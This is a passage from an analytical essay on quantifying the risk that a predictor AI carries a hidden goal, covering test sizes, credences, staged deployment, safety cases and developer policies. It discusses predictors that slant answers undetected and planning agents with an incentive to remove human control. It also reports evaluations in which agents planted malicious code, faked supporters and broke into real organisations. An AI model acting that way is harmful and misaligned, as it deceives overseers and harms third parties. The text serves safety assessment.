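Public safety tests for AI models are small by comparison. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which is not enough for the first row. The engineers at Sizewell B ran more than twice as many tests. A developer could afford a much larger campaign, but it would depend on more assumptions:

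| Clean queries | Failure rate supported | Comparable level | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 queries | Sizewell B's primary system | The questions are a fair sample of real ones, and people judge every answer correctly |
| 3 million | 1 in a million queries | Stricter than the Finnish level, but not the level for Sizewell B's whole protection system | A program can write independent, realistic questions, and an automated judge recognises the failures |
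| 3 billion | 1 in a billion queries | The UK EPR's protection system | As for 3 million, and no hidden condition is more common in use than in the tests |

The comparison treats one query as one demand. This is reasonable if an authority consults the predictor once before restarting a reactor, but not if one decision depends on hundreds of queries. If a hundred queries go into each decision and one slanted answer can spoil it, three billion clean queries only support the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 10 million decisions.

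The comparison with aviation depends on how often people use the predictor. At one query an hour, three billion test queries without a failure would match the level aviation demands for a single failure condition. At a billion queries a day, the same test result falls far short of that level.

Testers can correct some kinds of unfair sample quite cheaply. Bishop and Povyakalo divide demands into classes. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of class i in real use, and n<sub>i</sub> the number of clean tests in that class. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate in use is at most about

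3 × the largest value of p<sub>i</sub>/n<sub>i</sub>

In their example, testers run 3,000 tests across five classes. They expect one class to make up only 0.2 per cent of real demands, so they give it six tests. If its true share is 10.2 per cent, the exact bound rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 25. Running another 300 tests in this class beforehand would keep the bound below about one in 450, even if the true share of any one class is up to ten percentage points higher than expected. Adding 300 tests to every class would keep it at one in 1,000.

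Developers could do the same for a predictor by adding, for example, questions about rare diseases or unusual kinds of merger. But they have to know which classes exist, so the method does not work against a hidden condition that nobody has thought of.

### Converting a credence into a rate

All the levels so far are rates of failure. They cannot be compared directly with a credence that a predictor has a goal, because a predictor with a goal may act on it every day or never. In the earlier example, the credence in a goal was still about 1.1 per cent after unlimited clean tests. Comparing that figure with one failure in a billion hours requires an assumption about what a predictor with a goal would do.

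Let c be the assessor's credence that the predictor has a goal. Let v be the chance that such a predictor would cause a catastrophe during T hours of service. Counting at most one catastrophe, and ignoring other causes, the average rate per hour is

c × v / T

Ten years of service are 87,600 hours. To keep the average rate below one in a billion per hour over this period, the credence in a goal would have to be no higher than the following:

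| Chance that a predictor with a goal causes a catastrophe in ten years | Highest credence in a goal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 11,400 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,140 |
| 1% | 1 in 114 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 11 |

Matching aviation's rate therefore does not require a credence of one in a billion, but with a credence of 1.1 per cent, v could be no higher than about 0.8 per cent. Tests help little in estimating v, because the predictors that still matter are the ones that would have passed them.

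The comparison is probably too generous to the predictor, because its mistakes could do far more damage than the loss of an aircraft. The FAA's highest category covers everything from two deaths upward. Suppose the loss of an aircraft kills 200 people and a catastrophe caused by a predictor kills two million. To keep expected deaths per hour the same, the figures in the right-hand column would have to be 10,000 times lower. With v at 10 per cent, the highest acceptable credence would fall from one in 1,140 to about one in 11 million.

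The two risks are also spread differently, which an average rate per hour does not show. If one aircraft crashes because of a design fault, the authorities can ground the others and correct the fault. But if everyone relies on the same predictor and it has a goal, all its users are exposed at once, and they may not recognise the first harmful answers as a warning.

The Concorde calculation began with an observed accident rate. General-purpose predictors of the kind that Bengio and colleagues propose have no accident record, so a level for them would have to begin with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a government accepts one catastrophe in 10,000 years of service, as in the core melt example. It allots a tenth of this risk to hidden goals and leaves the rest for honest errors, misuse and other causes. The chance that a hidden goal causes a catastrophe within ten years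 must then be no more than one in 10,000. If v is 10 per cent, the highest acceptable credence in a goal is one in 1,000.

An assessor who still has a credence of 1.1 per cent after unlimited clean tests would miss this level by a factor of 11. A credence of one in 2,500 would meet it, if we treat a dangerous predictor as one with a goal. But the assessor who reached that figure was 99 per cent sure of each premise in the training argument and assumed that tests would expose nine out of ten dangerous predictors.

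## What follows if the required confidence cannot be reached

Once an assessor's credence in a hidden goal has settled at 1.1 per cent, more clean tests cannot lower it. Whoever decides whether to use the predictor can accept that credence and limit the damage a goal could do, extend use gradually, rely on the design, or wait. Most of these responses can be combined, and developers already combine several of them for other AI systems. The decision also depends on what people would use instead of the predictor.

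### Asking less of the claim

In the reliability engineering paper *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) treat the risk of running a possibly perfect system as a weighted sum, in which the system's design adds no risk if it is perfect and otherwise adds whatever risk its faults carry. They call it needlessly pessimistic to ignore the chance that the system has no faults.

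The earlier conversion of a credence into a rate did the same for a predictor. It multiplied c, the credence that the predictor has a goal, by v, the chance that a predictor with a goal would cause a catastrophe. If c is 1 per cent and v is one in 1,000 per year, the risk is one in 100,000 per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 1.1 in a billion per hour, which is close to aviation's limit for a single failure condition.

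The factors don't have to be independent to be multiplied, because v already applies to a predictor that has a goal and has passed every test. Such predictors may be better than most at hiding what they do, and so more dangerous.

By the rule of three, direct evidence for a v of one in 1,000 would take a combined 3,000 years of service without a catastrophe from predictors that have goals the tests miss. Nobody could identify those predictors, and even if someone could, they would not want to put them into service. Because v is an average, it may also hide large differences in risk between goals. If 99 out of 100 hidden goals are harmless and the other gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, v is one in 1,000.

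The case for a small v therefore has to come from what a predictor with a goal could do. Developers of earlier AI models could argue that their models were not capable of much. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that this was probably the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise considered capability tests sufficient for the models that existed then, though it expected the required evidence to change as models improved. That argument has since weakened. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence in August that its Astra model might reach the cybersecurity capability level the company calls Critical. A predictor worth consulting on hard questions would also have to be very capable.

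Limiting the predictor's opportunities is more promising. Suppose the simple circuit that blocks unsafe reactor restarts in the earlier example fails on one in 1,000 demands that arrive at random. If a predictor with a goal tried to cause an accident once a year, at a random time, v would be only one in 1,000. But if the predictor can work out from its context that a sensor is out of service this week, it can slant this week's answer. The assessor would then need confidence that the circuit has no such gaps, which a low average failure rate doesn't provide.

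Lu and Bengio want several partly independent controls around any capable AI system, including ordinary software checks, verification of an action's target, and human approval. They also describe a monitor that receives copies of the system's actions through a one-way channel, so it can observe the system without changing its inputs. Such controls could make v small when every harm has to pass through a few actions that people can check, but they do much less to prevent harm from a slanted forecast that a million people read and act on. For a general-purpose predictor, any estimate of v is likely to be a guess, and perhaps a worse one than the estimate of c.

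### Extending use in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest a way to start using a system before anyone can show that it is safe enough for its whole life. They developed the method for self-driving vehicles, where companies begin with a few test vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. They ask how much further use a clean record can justify.

The assessor starts with a credence P that the system will never have a mishap, meaning whatever event the assessor wants to avoid. After some amount of operation without one, Bishop and colleagues calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the assessor can still be, say, 95 per cent confident of no mishap. They assume the worst prior that is consistent with P. Let x be the chance that an imperfect system would have got through the operation so far. The chance that the system gets through k times as much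 again is

(P + (1 − P)x<sup>k + 1</sup>) / (P + (1 − P)x)

for whichever x makes this smallest. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst x is about 0.7 and the result is 94 per cent. So an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the system is perfect, and has seen a year of clean operation, can be 94 per cent confident of five more years at the same scale. They give the credence that an assessor needs at the start for different horizons:

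| Further operation, compared with the past | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| A fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| A twenty-fifth as much | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |

To rely on a predictor over a long horizon, an assessor must have nearly all the required confidence from the start. Short horizons require much less initial confidence. An assessor who thinks a predictor is no more likely than not to be free of goals could still extend its use by a fifth at 95 per cent confidence, and then by another fifth if all goes well.

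The horizon is measured in use, so it is reached sooner if use grows. When a fleet grows by the same number of vehicles each month, its total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed. For k = 5, that is 1.45 times, compared with 5 times for a fleet of constant size. In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon would have been ten years at the pilot's scale, but it falls to ten months when production starts. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon falls only to about 15 months.

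AI services can grow faster than any fleet. If the use of a predictor doubles every six months, its horizon stops growing and stays at about 15 months for k = 5. A sudden launch can shorten the horizon much further. If a predictor went from a year's trial at a million queries a day to a billion queries a day, it would reach its horizon in less than two days.

Some people who test AI models support staged use. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, say that no evaluation can positively guarantee that a model tends to behave as intended. They recommend that US agencies test models first where the stakes are low and the model has few permissions, move gradually to higher stakes, and report any worrying behaviour to the laboratory. OpenAI has had some success with staged use. It reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)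 that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

But people noticed and survived these failures. Staging does not make a first failure less likely. Suppose the assessor with even credence takes 38 steps, each extending total use by a fifth, so that use grows about a thousandfold. The worst-case risk is 5 per cent at each step but about 50 per cent over all 38, the same as if use had grown that much at once. Staging lets people stop after the first failure, which is valuable when a failure is one car crash but no help when it is an irreversible catastrophe.

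Developers can keep the stakes low in the early stages so that a first failure does little harm. This works if a predictor with a goal would also fail when little is at stake. If it would fail only on high-stakes questions, the early stages will show no failures whether or not it has a goal. The calculation above assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every demand, so in this case it would underestimate the risk on high-stakes questions.

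A predictor without memory can detect the right moment to act on a goal only from the question and its context. If developers add users but keep the kinds of question the same, the inputs will often contain no sign that the answers now reach a million people instead of a thousand. A clean record from the smaller group is then reasonable evidence about the larger one. Developers can't rely on that record when they use the predictor for a new kind of decision, such as whether to shut down a national power grid, because the question itself reveals the higher stakes.

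Test results for one version of a predictor also may not count for the next. Bishop and colleagues say that an earlier version's clean record can count for a later one if the developer shows convincingly that the changes did not reduce safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work that extends the method to vehicles whose software changes, again under assumptions about improvement. To make such an argument for a retrained predictor, the developer would have to show that the new training had not introduced a goal.

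### Relying on the design and stating the judgement

A regulator could approve a predictor the way aviation regulators approve software, based on audits of how it was built. Auditors would have to confirm that its training was consequence-invariant and its scaffold sound. The safety case for Scientist AI is roughly of this kind and centres on a theorem about training. A major advantage of such a case is that it can provide evidence against goals that no test would reveal.

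Aviation, however, has decades of experience with its practices, and even expensive, carefully checked software has failed badly. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both teams of engineers presumably had good reasons for confidence. Developers of predictors have no finished examples to learn from about how often such confidence is misplaced.

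A developer who relies on design can set out the reasons in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case doesn't have to contain a probability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risks, which leaves open how much risk is unacceptable.

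If the developer does give a number, it will be a judgement, and it will be quite sensitive to the credence placed in each premise. In the earlier example, 99 per cent credence in each of four premises gave a risk of up to one in 250. That becomes one in 50 with 95 per cent credence in each, and one in 2,500 with 99.9 per cent. Few people could credibly say which of the three credences is right for a new theory of neural network training, and the highest of these risks is 50 times the lowest.

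If the required confidence cannot be reached, it seems better to give a range for the risk and say which premise accounts for most of the spread. Some aviation engineers prefer to leave the number out for software, but whoever approves the predictor is accepting some level of risk either way, and without a number nobody else can see what it is. If two experts put the risk at one in 50 and one in 2,500, and they disagree mainly about whether training could favour dangerous predictors by accident, researchers at least know what to study next.

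### Not building or deploying yet

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, a group that includes Bengio, proposed a ban on some AI systems in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They are concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects far in the future, and they focus on agents trained to maximise a reward. The people who control the reward may at some point withhold it, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has a strong incentive to remove their control if it gets the opportunity.

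Testing would probably not reveal this tendency. An agent may behave well in a test that gives it no real opportunity to misbehave, and still misbehave when it gets one later. A test that included a real opportunity would be more informative, but the agent might succeed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

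This applies less to a predictor, which is much safer to test because it only returns a number, although the people who read the number could still be misled. The incentive also depends on a reward for consequences, which consequence-invariant training is supposed to remove. Bengio and Cohen both worked on the Scientist AI proposal as well, and supporting a ban on such agents is consistent with supporting the development of predictors.

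The weakness of the tests does carry over. If training went wrong and left a predictor with long-term goals, it would be a planning agent with very limited means of acting, and its answers might not reveal this. A regulator enforcing the ban could not rely on tests to decide whether it covered a given system. It would be more practical to define the ban by training method, which auditors can inspect. Rules based on behaviour might miss predictors altogether. *Position* (2025), for example, argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they can carry out autonomously. Such a rule would apply to the scaffold around a predictor but hardly to the predictor itself.

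Someone could still favour waiting on the more general ground that a catastrophe might be permanent, while a delay would be temporary. Suppose a year of research would reduce our estimate of the probability that the predictor has a goal from 1.1 per cent to 0.11 per cent. Suppose also that a predictor with a goal would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills two million people, and that nobody could withdraw it once the world depended on it. Waiting a year would then save about 2,000 lives on average. If the predictor would have saved more lives than that during the year, for example by speeding up the search for drugs, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If the catastrophe would kill two billion people, waiting would save about two million lives on average, and the case for it would be very strong.

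These figures are invented, but they illustrate the main disagreement. People have little reason to wait if they expect a catastrophe to be limited or doubt that a year of research would help much, but they have strong reason to wait if they think human extinction is possible. Even if deployment waits, researchers probably still need to build predictors, including some with planted goals, to develop the better methods.

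The most practical objection to a delay is that other developers would carry on. Delaying only predictors could leave people relying for longer on AI systems that certainly pursue goals.

### Comparing predictors with systems built to pursue goals

This comparison is quite favourable to predictors, given how agents already in use have behaved. Lu and Bengio describe an evaluation in which AISI gave agents internet access, with safeguards against hacking switched off, to see what they could do. One agent was supposed to attack a simulated target. It found a real public software project with a similar name and submitted malicious code to it, in an attempt to get systems connected to the target to install the code. It invented online identities to make it seem that other people supported the change, and kept pressing the human maintainer after somebody had identified the code as harmful.

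In another set of evaluations, agents using Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, and a newer one stopped. The test conditions were unusual, so we can't infer from them how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. But the break-ins do show that agents pursue goals in ways nobody intended, whereas the predictor's hidden goal is so far only a possibility to which we can assign a probability.

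One proposed job for the predictor is to check what such agents intend to do. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action and a goal-free predictor fails to recognise the harm 5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the credence in a hidden goal is 1.1 per cent and that, at worst, a predictor with a goal approves everything. The chance that the action goes ahead is

0.989 × 0.05 + 0.011 × 1 ≈ 0.06

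or 6 per cent. Without any check it would go ahead for certain. The possibility of a hidden goal adds only about one percentage point, and even a credence of 10 per cent would leave the total below 15 per cent. For this job, then, an assessor doesn't need anything like one in a billion.

The benefit would be lost if operators trusted the predictor enough to give their agents more than about 17 times as many chances to do harm, because more harmful actions would then go ahead than before. The calculation also counts only harms that the agent proposes. It leaves out the effect of the predictor's own slanted forecasts, which may matter more than the actions it lets through once people consult it about everything.

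A comparison with agents can also set the standard too low, because a system can be safer than a dangerous alternative and still be too dangerous to use. Agents are not the only alternative. For restarting a reactor, the alternative might be the engineers and fixed procedures already in use, and a predictor that is safer than an agent may well be less safe than they are. It is also uncertain whether a predictor in a scaffold would remain safer than an agent once it could do everything an agent can, because the complete system would then plan and act too.

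A regulator can quantify the comparison when the alternative has a long record. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving vehicle would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe. If an assessor began with 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle was 100 times safer than American drivers, 69 million miles would be enough. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI agents.

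### What developers and regulators now require

OpenAI has moved towards requiring a written safety argument, but the requirements it has described concern procedures, not failure rates. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

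According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the argument has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. OpenAI also intends to track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

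OpenAI sets time targets for some of its controls, but these limit how long an incident may last and don't measure how likely one is. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal use and release. To move from one stage to the next, a model must pass a safety review, in which reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for its capabilities and access. The company has also held models back, including GPT‑6.1 Astra. This approach combines staged use, a reasoned case and temporary refusal to deploy, and leaves reviewers to decide what counts as sufficient.

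Earlier company policies were similar in this respect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set out when to halt development or deployment because a developer's safeguards were inadequate for the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its processes for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks to models covered by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asks the US Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Such requirements would not depend on the probability that a model has a hidden goal.

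None of the requirements described here sets a maximum failure rate or a maximum credence in a goal, so a developer could meet them without saying how much risk remained. A developer could start with the dissenting report, where the training team and the dissenter could each give their own values of c and v, with reasons. If the team said 1 per cent and one in 1,000 a year, and the dissenter said 10 per cent and one in 100, their estimates of the yearly risk would be one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The leaders with a veto would then have to decide which estimate they believed and whether it was low enough.
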